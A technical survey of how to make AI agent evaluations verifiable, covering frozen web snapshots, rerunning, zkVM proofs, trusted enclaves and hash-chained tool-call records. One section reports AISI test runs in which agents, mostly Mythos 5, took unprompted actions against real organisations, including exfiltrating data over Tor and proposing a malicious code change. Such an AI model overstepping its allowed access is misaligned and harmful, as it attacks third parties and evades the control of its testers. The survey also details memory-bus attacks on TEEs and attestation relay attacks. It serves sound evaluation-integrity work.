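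Each of the 208 scenarios lists a customer's goal, some facts about the customer and the database, and the expected result. One language model plays the customer and another plays the tools. A third reads the record of the run and works out what the database would contain at the end. Judges then compare this with the expected result. The simulated tools invented information in 1.3% of runs, and the simulated customer did so in 0.7%. With a weaker model tracking the database, the rate for tools rose to 3.6%.

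The scores depended heavily on which model judged them. GPT-5 completed 85.8% of the tasks in the standard setup but 75.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. When Gemini also simulated the customer and the tools, GPT-5 scored 86.6%. The ranking of the models changed much less. A committed evaluation of this kind has to fix every supporting model and its prompts as well as the random numbers. Outsiders can't obtain the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini, so a simulation that others can rerun needs models with public weights.

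### How quickly live tests break

Without a snapshot, a test can stop working within months. *WebForge* (2026) cites a study in which 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection based on real websites, expired within a year. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 47% of tasks were invalid or had outdated solutions. The second figure includes tasks that an agent could still complete with a different sequence of clicks, which probably explains part of the difference.

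People also handle broken tests in different ways. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) leaves out 55 that were listed as outdated and beyond repair by Browser Use, which makes software for web agents. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) objects that many of those 55 were merely difficult. Another company, Skyvern, made some tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. Such choices can change a score. An agent that solved 500 tasks would score 78% on the full set, but 85% without the 55 discarded tasks if it had failed all of them.

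Answer keys also go out of date. In a set of 100 public tasks on live sites, *WebFovea* (2026) found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. The testers couldn't reach 16 sites from their network.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the effect on scores. Its 77 tasks ask agents for things like product recommendations and travel plans, and the scorer checks each claim against the live version of the page that the agent cites. When Huang and colleagues rescored a saved set of answers, the average fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. They also ran three agents again after 30 days, scored the new answers immediately, and found no systematic decline, so the saved answers lost points because the web had changed, not because it had become harder to use.

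A scorer that opens live pages introduces unproved inputs, just as the agent does. A dishonest developer could run the scorer on several days and publish the best result. The snapshot should therefore include every page that the scorer reads.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical questions, reran three models after five days with their random choices switched off, and 46.5% of the results close to the pass threshold flipped. The paper attributes this partly to changes in the live APIs and partly to erratic use of tools, but doesn't separate the two. Freezing the environment would remove only the API changes.

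### Do frozen tests give the same scores?

Three studies compared frozen copies with live search. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gave eleven models 89 research tasks, once on the live web and once in RetroSearch, which serves saved pages. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on a subset of its English report-writing tasks. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 with Google's live search as a reference point for BrowseComp-Plus. The table gives scores out of 100.

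| Study | Model | Live web | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | o3 | 51 | 46 |
| Bosse and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 48 | 39 |
| Bosse and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 46 |
| Bosse and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 20 | 24 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8 | 57.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 | 59.9 | 55.9 or 70.1 |

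Nine of the eleven models Bosse and colleagues tested did worse on the frozen copy, and the average score fell by about three points. The strong models mostly stayed near the top, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to a tie for first. Some of these changes are probably noise, because there were only 89 tasks and two attempts at each.

Xie and colleagues' total scores barely changed between their frozen collection and the live web, and they conclude that the collection is a reliable substitute for web search. The component scores are less reassuring, because Qwen3-235B cited 36.3% of the required documents in the frozen version but 28.0% on the live web, where higher scores on other components made up for the difference.

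On the same frozen documents, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with a modern embedding model, and its live score fell between the two. The choice of search method mattered more than whether the web was frozen, so a frozen score is best read as a score with a particular collection and search tool. The models in all three studies are at least a year old, and Bosse and colleagues warn that more capable agents may look for pages that nobody saved.

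Missing pages can bias a score in either direction. Every agent fails the task if the snapshot lacks a page with key information, but the task becomes easier if the snapshot lacks pages that would have misled an agent on the live web. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem especially important, because a designer can predict the route to the right answer more easily than the many routes to wrong ones. To make gaps less likely, they saved a median of 10,000 to 111,000 pages per task, depending on the task type.

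In DR³-Eval, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 70.7 with a small collection of pages for each task and 65.6 with one eight times as large, although both contained all the useful pages. Removing the deliberately misleading pages raised every tested model's score. A developer that could choose the filler pages would therefore have some control over the score, so it should not build its own snapshot.

RetroSearch is also only partly frozen. It sends each query to live Google search and removes any result that isn't in its database, so the order of the results still depends on Google's current ranking. Nobody could recompute that order from a committed index, so a committed evaluation would need its own search engine.

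Freezing the environment removes some realism, whatever the designer does. Bosse and colleagues' agents could read pages but not click on anything, and they never encountered a site that was down or that blocked bots. *TimeWarp* (2026) lists bot blocking among the reasons live tests are hard to repeat. But anyone who wants to know whether an agent can book a flight next week also needs to know whether it can cope with blocking.

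### Keeping agents away from real systems

A frozen environment can also protect outsiders from the agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on machines with internet access. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

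The UK's AISI found that agents acted against real people or organisations without permission 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

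If AISI had given the agents a copy of a code repository and no internet access, they could have attacked only the copy. Publishing a root doesn't block internet access, so the harness also has to run on a network that blocks outside traffic. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open web. Membership checks would have exposed the error afterwards, because replies from real servers aren't in the snapshot, but they wouldn't have stopped the attacks.

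### Answers that leak

Publishing a snapshot so that anyone can check it also lets anyone train a model on it. GPT-5 answered 26% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching, and o3 answered 20%, while most other models answered less than 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two models may have seen the questions in training. On *LiveBrowseComp*, a newer test on which every agent scores below 2% without search, agents with search scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, the source of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. The newer questions may be harder, so the gap can't all be attributed to memorization.

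Live tests also leak, since anyone can post the answers online and an agent can find them. A snapshot at least fixes what the agent can look up, and some tests need that. FutureSearch asks agents to forecast events that have already happened, using 2,386 questions and a frozen collection of web pages, because an agent on the live web could look up the outcomes.

A designer can keep the snapshot secret until the developer has committed to the model, in this order:

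1. The designer publishes the snapshot's root.
2. The developer publishes the commitment to the model's weights.
3. The designer hands over the snapshot, and the test begins.

The root stops the designer from changing the pages to favour or harm a particular model, and the second step stops the developer from training the tested model on those pages. The random number in each leaf stops outsiders from confirming guesses about which pages are in the tree. The protection against training lasts for only one test, because the developer can train its next model on everything it received. A designer who wants to reuse the tasks would have to run the agent's environment on its own machines.

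### Who vouches for the copy?

A Merkle root proves that the snapshot hasn't changed since the designer published the root, but not that the pages ever matched the real websites. Whoever made the snapshot could have added a helpful line to the supplier's price list before computing the root, and every membership proof would still be valid.

Archivists deal with this by signing their copies, as Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification* describes. Each WACZ package lists the hashes of its files, and the person or organisation that made the archive signs a hash of that list. The signer can use an anonymous key or one that belongs to a domain name. With a domain name, an independent timestamp service also signs, and the verifier checks that the stated creation time is within ten minutes of the timestamp.

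The Associated Press has used such an archive in a news article. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) describes an embedded tweet that Starling Lab had archived and signed. If the author deleted the tweet, readers could still confirm that Starling Lab had made the archive at the stated time, but they would have to trust Starling Lab about what the tweet said. Webrecorder acknowledges this limit, which comes from TLS itself.

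An independent witness to the TLS session can remove much of the need for that trust if it takes part when the designer copies the page. The overhead is also more acceptable than in a live test, because the designer incurs it once and every later run can use the same copy. At one second per page, roughly what TLSNotary measured for short replies in its faster mode, a million pages would take about 12 days over a single connection.

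Checking a random sample of an unwitnessed snapshot would take less work but would rarely catch a careful cheat, who needs to alter only one page. An auditor who compared 10,000 pages out of a million with independent copies would have a 1% chance of finding the altered page. Checking the few dozen pages that the agent opened makes more sense. The auditor needs copies from about the same date. Public archives can sometimes supply these, although Bosse and colleagues found that most news sites block the crawler of Common Crawl, a large public archive.

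How much this matters depends on who built the snapshot. Readers who trust an independent designer's tasks and answers have little reason to doubt the designer's pages, and pages for a fictional shop have no original to misrepresent. But if the developer itself copied the supplier's price list, readers should insist on a witness or an independent copy.

A frozen snapshot of the environment can contain the responses to the first two tool calls in the import task. For the third, it can fix the sandbox's software and starting files, but it can't contain the output of a script that the agent hasn't written yet.

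## Can the work done inside the sandbox be proved?

In the import task's third tool call, the agent's script reads the supplier's prices and the freight company's charges, combines them for forty products and saves the results in costs.csv. The image digest fixes the software that runs the script, and the proof about the model fixes the script's text. But the developer can discard the script's output and put a correct costs.csv in its place. To rule this out, a verifier can run the script again, check a cryptographic proof of the run, or rely on a chip that signs a statement about the run.

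### Running the script again

Rerunning the script is the simplest check. The verifier loads the committed container image, adds the price list and charges from the first two turns, runs it, and compares the hash of the new costs.csv with the developer's. For forty products this should take about a second.

The comparison only works if the same inputs always give the same output, and ordinary programs often break that rule:

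- A script that writes the current time into the file gets a different hash on every run.
- Python changes how it hashes text each time it starts, so a script that loops over a set of product names may write its rows in a different order.
- Threads that add numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.
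- A file that the script downloads may have changed since the first run.

As with the booking database, the designer can fix the clock and the random numbers, and can also allow only one thread and cut off the network. For software that won't run under those restrictions, the designer can use a record-and-replay tool such as rr, a Linux debugger that began at Mozilla. These tools work because a program is predictable between its contacts with the outside. During recording, rr runs one thread at a time. It logs everything the operating system returns, such as times and network data, and the instruction at which it switches threads. During replay, it feeds the logged values back at the same points, so the program repeats itself exactly.

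Engineers built these tools for debugging, where nobody has a reason to forge the log. In an evaluation, the developer makes the recording. A replay shows that the output follows from the log, but the developer may have invented the log. Suppose the agent's script guesses a password at random in a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer could write random numbers into the log that make every guess wrong, and the replay would confirm the failure. Each kind of log entry therefore needs its own safeguard. The designer can supply the random seed after the developer has committed to the model, and set a fixed rule for switching threads. Any network reply in the log needs the same evidence as a reply to the agent itself.

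Anyone who reruns the work also needs the files. If the freight company's licence forbids sharing its charges, the developer can't give them to every sceptical reader. In a coding benchmark, anyone who reruns the scorer sees the hidden tests and could leak them. In a cybersecurity test, the script may be a working attack. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can still rerun everything, but other people have to take the auditor's word for the result.

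### Finding the first wrong step

If the auditor and the developer get different results, a regulator can use bisection to settle the dispute without repeating the whole run. Bisection needs a deterministic machine whose complete state (memory and registers) each side can summarise in a Merkle root.

Suppose the run took a billion steps, and both sides agree on the starting root but disagree on the final one. The regulator asks each for the root after step 500 million. If the two roots match, the first difference lies in the second half of the run; otherwise it lies in the first half. The regulator keeps halving the interval. Since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, at most 30 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, where both sides agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The regulator then executes that one instruction, using only the few values it reads or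 writes and Merkle paths to show they belong to the agreed state. Lying in the earlier rounds doesn't help, because a liar always ends up defending a step that gives the wrong result.

Some blockchain systems, called optimistic rollups, already use this method. They accept a claimed result unless someone challenges it within a set period, often about a week. Their security depends on at least one honest party rerunning the computation, because otherwise a false result stands. In an evaluation, that party is the auditor, who still needs all the files and does all the work. The regulator has less to check, and sees a handful of numbers from the script's memory instead of the freight company's full list.

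### Turning machine steps into equations

A zkVM proof lets a reader check the run without repeating it or seeing the files. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes how the prover writes the run as a table with one row for each processor cycle and columns for the registers. The prover then shows that every row follows from the previous one under the processor's rules.

Take an instruction that adds registers 1 and 2 and puts the sum in register 3. Let a and b be the values in registers 1 and 2, and let c′ be the value of register 3 in the next row. A 32-bit register wraps around at 2^32, so the correct sum is a + b or a + b − 2^32. Two equations express this:

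- u(1 − u) = 0
- q(c′ − a − b + u·2^32) = 0

The first equation forces u to be 0 or 1, depending on whether the sum wrapped around. In the second, q is 1 in rows that contain an addition and 0 elsewhere, so the equation applies only to additions. More equations require c′ to fit in 32 bits, the other registers to stay the same and the program to move to its next instruction.

The proof system treats each column as the values of a polynomial. The prover commits to these polynomials before the verifier reveals where it will test them. If even one row breaks an equation, the corresponding polynomial identity fails at nearly every point. The verifier can therefore check a few random points instead of a billion rows.

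Memory needs a separate check that every read returns the value last written to that address. One common method lists all reads and writes in time order, and again sorted by address. The prover shows that the two lists have the same entries, using the kind of product equation that V3DB uses for search results. The proof also compares each read with the entry before it in the sorted list.

The agent writes its script during the test, so nobody can compile it and inspect the result beforehand. The designer can commit to a compiled Python interpreter and treat the script as one of its inputs. Outsiders then have one fixed program to test for the compiler bugs that Tan and colleagues warn about. The proof shows that this interpreter, given the script from the model's output and the committed files, produced a costs.csv with a certain hash.

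### What a proof costs

Proving time grows with the number of cycles, which is roughly the number of instructions. *Unaligned Incentives* cautions that this is a simplification, because provers also build auxiliary tables that an exact estimate has to include.

*Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, April 2026) reports that the OpenVM zkVM proved 19.4 million cycles a second on one Nvidia 5090 graphics card, or a billion in about 52 seconds, and 964 million a second on 64 cards. The test was adapted from CoreMark, a general benchmark for small processors, so it is a better guide to how fast agents' tools could be proved than the Ethereum blocks on which zkVM makers usually compete. According to Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026), a July preview of the next version proved Ethereum blocks about 1.7 times as fast, but Sun advises against using it in production.

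Speed varies widely between zkVMs. In an older comparison on an Nvidia H100, ZKsync measured 21.8 million cycles a second for its own Airbender, 3.45 million for SP1 Turbo and 1.1 million for RISC Zero. These speeds exclude the step that merges partial proofs. All these figures come from companies that make zkVMs.

Boundless, a market where independent operators sell proofs, gives a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles. The table below combines that price with Sun's April speeds, assuming that an ordinary processor core executes three billion instructions a second, that starting Python and running a short script takes 100 million instructions, and that the test suite keeps one core busy for one minute and the browser for ten.

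| Tool call | Instructions | One card | 64 cards | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python script | 100 million | 5 s | 0.1 s | $0.004 |
| One-minute test suite | 180 billion | 2.6 hours | 3 minutes | $7.20 |
| Ten-minute browser session | 1.8 trillion | 26 hours | 31 minutes | $72 |

These are rough estimates. Fixed costs will make the short script's proof slower than shown, and a script that loads a large data library could need ten or twenty times as many instructions. Even so, proving the import script is practical. Proving a test suite is practical for a few important tasks, but not for thousands of attempts.

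The estimated price of proving a browser is probably far too low. A browser needs an operating system, many threads and a graphics system, none of which a zkVM provides. The developer would have to prove an emulator running all of these, which would multiply the instruction count. Boundless advertises a total capacity of 400 trillion cycles a day, or 4.6 billion a second, which is about the clock rate of a single fast processor core.

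Proving can also expose confidential inputs. Some zkVMs produce short proofs that aren't zero-knowledge, and a developer that buys proofs from a market normally has to give the seller its inputs. Those inputs include the freight company's charges, so the developer should run a zero-knowledge prover on its own machines.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment runs software at close to normal speed, and instead of a proof it provides a statement signed by the chip. Checking such a statement from a distance is called remote attestation. For the import script, it could work like this:

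1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old statement.
2. The machine loads the sandbox software into the TEE, and the chip records hashes of the firmware and the software, known as measurements.
3. The software runs the script and hashes the random number, the starting files, the script and costs.csv together. It passes this hash to the chip.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the hash with a key that the hardware vendor has certified.
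5. The verifier checks the signature and the vendor's certificates, recomputes the hash, and compares the measurements with those of software it has built from published source code.

The last comparison is essential because a valid signature alone shows only that some program ran in a TEE, and that program could accept any costs.csv the developer supplies.

### A complete audit inside an enclave

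Schnabl and colleagues built their Attestable Audits around this kind of statement. The protocol has three stages, and each starts in a fresh TEE that generates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key. Anyone uploading a secret first checks the attestation, then encrypts the secret so that only that TEE can read it.

In an optional first stage, the developer uploads its model, and the TEE compresses it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. For the audit, the developer uploads the compressed model, and the auditor uploads the test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side can't tamper with the attestation. The TEE then outputs one aggregate result, publishes the signed statement in a public log and shuts down. When customers later use the model, another TEE loads the audit statements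 and runs only weights whose hash matches. Each answer comes with a statement linking it to the weights, the prompt and the audit result.

In their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies).

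| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics card, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics card. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics cards with TEE support to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

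These figures are more encouraging for tools than for models. The enclave itself slowed the processor by only about 10%. The price doubled because the enclave needed a larger rented machine, and the rest of the gap came from running a language model without a graphics card. Scripts, test suites and browsers mostly run on ordinary processors already, so a TEE should add far less to their cost when they don't move much data.

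The prototype didn't test any tools. Every prompt was a single question with a single answer, and the model had no access to the web. In principle, the audit code could include a harness and a Python interpreter, and the signed hash could cover the trace as well as the score. Heavy network use would be harder, because a Nitro enclave communicates only through its host machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that this connection becomes a severe bottleneck at high volumes.

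### Reading secrets off the memory bus

Schnabl and colleagues' threat model includes attackers with physical access, and the design relies on memory encryption to stop them. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 undermine that protection on Intel and AMD chips.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and lets an attacker watch the data passing between them. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

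The data on the bus is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel moved to this design as it expanded encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The design lets an attacker recognise values without decrypting them, which is enough to steal a signing key.

To make a signature, the chip's software picks a one-time secret k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. It processes k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it looks up an entry in a table. The attackers recorded the encrypted entries while the software filled the table. They then watched which entry it used at each step, which revealed k. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s, computed from a hash z of the message, so knowing k gives the private key d:

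d = (s·k − z)/r,

with the arithmetic done modulo the size of the curve's group. One observed signature was enough.

The attackers stole the key that Intel machines use to certify their attestation keys. With it, they could certify their own keys and sign a statement about any program, whether or not it had run in a TEE. They also passed off an attestation from another computer's Nvidia hardware as their own, and ran a language-model application without protection while it appeared to pass Nvidia's checks. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key from a program running inside a protected virtual machine.

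The attack requires physical access to the server and a modified operating system kernel. An outsider would struggle to get either, but a developer that runs an evaluation in its own data centre already has both. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes. WireTap, a similar attack on older DDR4 machines, took under 45 minutes.

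The third attack, Battering RAM, uses a module that costs less than 50 euros. It manipulates the signals between processor and memory to reach areas that should be off limits. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built it, and KU Leuven says it works against both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its products' protections don't cover such physical attacks. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no mitigations. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so existing machines will stay vulnerable.

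### Who owns the machine?

The attacks matter less if the machine is somewhere the developer can't touch it. But an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that the attestation looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage.

Not all cloud companies' attestations show where the machine is. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's and Amazon's do, because they carry the company's signature. Google's attestations for protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD chips had no such signature, although Google was reportedly working on one. Amazon's Nitro design, which Schnabl and colleagues used, does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

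Intel has proposed a general solution, Platform Ownership Endorsement. A data centre's owner keeps an inventory of its processors and signs a statement that it owns the machine with a given identifier. The chip includes the same identifier in its attestations, so a verifier can match the two. If the owner sells the machine, a factory reset changes the identifier and invalidates the old endorsement. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also relies on an organisation to vouch for a machine and is designed to work across different makes of TEE.

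For an evaluation, the endorsement has to come from someone other than the developer. Google's signature on a machine in its own data centre would mean little in a test of Gemini. Running the same test on several TEEs from different vendors and hosted by different companies would make a forged result much harder, since a single uncompromised machine would return a different result. But every extra machine that holds the weights or the secret tasks is another place they could leak from, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

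### A genuine statement on the wrong connection

Another flaw affects connections to a TEE, and some forms of it can be exploited without physical access. A test designer who wants to send secret tasks to an enclave can use attested TLS, in which the enclave provides its signed statement as part of the connection, so that the designer knows what software is at the other end. Many systems send the statement during the handshake.

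A dishonest developer can put an ordinary server between the designer and a real enclave. The designer sends a random number to this server, which forwards it to the enclave and returns the enclave's signed statement. The signature, software and random number are all correct, so the designer sends the secret tasks to the ordinary server, which reads them.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven ways of tying the statement to the connection. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and finds all seven insecure. The underlying problem is that the enclave produces its statement before the key that will encrypt the application's data exists, so the statement can't cover that key (Van Lare, 2026, *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*).

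The difficulty of the attack depends on the design. Sardar (2026) shows that an attacker can relay a statement that contains only the client's random number. If the statement also contains the enclave's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina make this point about their own affected product, Cocos AI. They accept that nothing else ties the statement to the session, but consider the protocol secure as long as the key never leaves the enclave.

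That is a reasonable defence against remote attackers, though memory-bus attacks weaken it on a developer's own hardware. Sardar and colleagues add that keys can be guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this broke any particular attested TLS product.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the statement can cover the session's final key. One vendor, Privasys, switched to this method in September 2026. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's AI system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable. Whichever method a system uses, the client should send nothing confidential until it has checked the statement. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a client that enforces this by holding back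 its outgoing data.

The flaw doesn't invalidate a signed result, because a statement that contains the hash of costs.csv means the same thing whichever connection delivered it. It endangers secret tasks and weights on their way into an enclave, and any harness that accepts a tool's output just because it arrived over an attested connection. The enclave should therefore sign each output as well.

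### Choosing a method for each tool

| Method | What readers have to trust | Cost | Who sees the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Whoever reran it, or nobody if they do it themselves | About the same as the original run | Everyone who reruns it |
| Rerun with bisection | At least one honest checker, and the referee | A full rerun, plus up to 30 rounds for a billion steps | The checkers; the referee sees a few values |
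| zkVM | The proof system and the compiled program | About $0.04 per billion cycles | Only whoever makes the proof, if it is zero-knowledge |
| TEE | The chip vendor and whoever has physical access | About twice the price of an ordinary machine in Schnabl and colleagues' test | Nobody, unless someone breaks the hardware |

If the developer may show the freight company's charges to others, rerunning the import script is the obvious choice. If the charges are confidential, a zkVM proof is worth using, since it should cost around a cent and doesn't depend on who owns the machine. A browser session is too large for a zkVM proof, so it needs either a TEE in a data centre that the developer doesn't control, or a verifier that runs the sandbox itself and returns the output to the harness. A government institute might prefer to run the sandbox itself for cybersecurity tests anyway, because it could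 then also block the agent's access to real systems.

Each of these methods provides evidence about a single tool call but doesn't show where that call's inputs came from. A developer could prove that the script ran correctly on a price list the agent never downloaded, so the files going into the third call have to match what the first two returned.

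## How are many turns tied into one checkable record?

At the end of the import task, the developer has an attestation for the price list, another for the freight charges, and a proof that the script ran correctly. All three can be valid even if they come from different runs. The agent sends the freight company the same request each time, so an attested reply from Monday also matches the request in Tuesday's run. If the company changed its charges in between and the answer key uses the old ones, the developer can give the agent Monday's reply on Tuesday, and its attestation will still be valid.

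Leaving out a call can change the result too. If the agent replaced a correct costs.csv with a wrong one in a fourth call, a record that stopped after the third would turn a failure into a pass. And if a task requires the agent to ask a customer before placing an order, but the agent ordered first, the developer could swap the two calls in the record to hide the violation.

### A chain through the three calls

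A hash chain ties turns into one record by making each turn's entry depend on all the entries before it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes one for agent sessions. A server that the researcher doesn't control signs the first link, which contains the session's identity and start time, and signs the last link when the session closes.

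For the import task, the auditor could start the run by sending a random number n. The harness then computes

ℓ_0 = H(run number, n, c_W, task commitment, hash of the harness).

After each turn, it hashes a new entry e_t together with the previous link.

| Turn | What the entry e_t contains | New link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hashes of the tool call a_1, the price list o_1 and its attestation | ℓ_1 = H(e_1, ℓ_0) |
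| 2 | Hashes of a_2, the charges o_2 and their attestation | ℓ_2 = H(e_2, ℓ_1) |
| 3 | Hashes of a_3, the sandbox's files before and after the script, the printed output o_3 and the proof of the run | ℓ_3 = H(e_3, ℓ_2) |

The auditor signs ℓ_3. To check the record, a reader recomputes every link from ℓ_0. If the developer has since altered the price list, the hash of o_1 changes, and so do all three links, so the last link no longer matches the signature. Removing or swapping entries has the same effect. The reader can also confirm that the script worked on the files that the first two calls returned, because the file hashes in the third entry must match those of o_1 and o_2.

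This protects the record only once the auditor has signed it. Until then, the developer computes the links and can put Monday's freight reply into Tuesday's chain. To prevent that, the notary has to sign the current link, ℓ_1, along with its attestation of the freight session. Monday's attestation then contains Monday's link, which doesn't match Tuesday's because it depends on a different random number. The signature also shows that the developer had fixed the first turn before the second session ended. A TEE can include the link in the hash it signs, and a zkVM proof can take it as a public input. Pages from a frozen snapshot don't need this protection, since they are the same in every run.

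### Who keeps the last link?

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chained log of ten entries against five kinds of tampering, including deleted entries, reordered entries and forged tags. The checker caught all 500 attempts. But the log used HMAC tags, so a developer with the key could rewrite the whole log.

A chain without a key has a similar weakness. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a log for robots controlled by language models, points out that an attacker can delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. It proposes signing the latest link or storing it with a separate service, and doing this after every privileged action if the stakes are high.

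Detecting entries missing from the end of a log requires a separate check. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that a keyed chain exposes altered and reordered entries, but exposes a shortened log only with an authenticated checkpoint that records the log's length. In an evaluation, the developer might also stop recording before anyone signs the log, so the scoring rule should accept a trace only if the model's last output is a final answer.

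If readers don't trust the same auditor, the developer can publish the links on a public blockchain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) group events into batches, compute a Merkle root M_t for each batch, and publish R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1)). This makes it hard for the developer to show an auditor one history and a regulator another. Recording added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events with batches of 100. They accept that a log service or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper when the parties can agree on one in advance.

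A chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly leave that problem aside. Keita and Homan's software commits each entry before the action takes effect, but they acknowledge that it can't withstand someone who controls the operating system, as a developer does on its own machines. Evidence about the model's inputs can reveal some unrecorded events. Each context h_(t+1) has to contain the previous observation, so a tool call missing from the record would show up in the model's next input. This evidence wouldn't reveal changes that the developer makes to the sandbox between calls. To catch those, the reader has to check that the sandbox's files before each call match its files after the previous one.

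A run may branch when a harness tries several continuations and keeps the best, or when one agent starts others. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles the first case for chatbot conversations. When a user asks for a new answer, the system starts a second branch and keeps the old one. One Merkle root covers the ends of all branches, and the user and the server both sign a root that covers the whole account. For the second case, Keita and Homan name the acting agent in every entry and record which agent started which.

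### An agent as a list of parts to check

A chain fixes the order of the evidence, but the reader still has to know what evidence to expect for each part of the agent. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues propose Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a framework for this. It is meant for people who rely on an agent that someone else hosts, and the paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

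VET treats an agent as a core (the language model) and a set of tools. Its execution trace lists the model's text at each step and records every tool call as a triple (t, x, r) of the tool's name, input and result. An output counts as authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as text or as an input to a tool.

Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which describes every component and specifies how to check it. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so changing the model, a tool or a notary's key produces a different agent. For the import task, the document might contain the following:

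| Component | Description | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Model version and API address | Notary's public key and protocol version |
| Supplier's price list | Web address | Public key of an enclave that relays the page |
| Freight charges | API address | Notary's public key and protocol version |
| Sandbox | Digest of the container image | Key for checking zkVM proofs |

A developer could publish the identifier before the test as part of its commitments. A committed evaluation with secret weights would also need c_W in the document, because a version name alone doesn't determine the weights.

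The resulting records have no standard format yet, which Grigor and colleagues consider an obstacle to wider use. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed a format to the IETF in February, and the first version of the draft expired in August.

### From the model's words to a web request and back

The model reads and writes text, but a notary attests an HTTP exchange, so VET uses two deterministic functions for each tool to convert between them. Inject turns the model's tool call into a request, and Parse turns the server's response into the text that the model receives. The identity document contains hashes of both functions' code.

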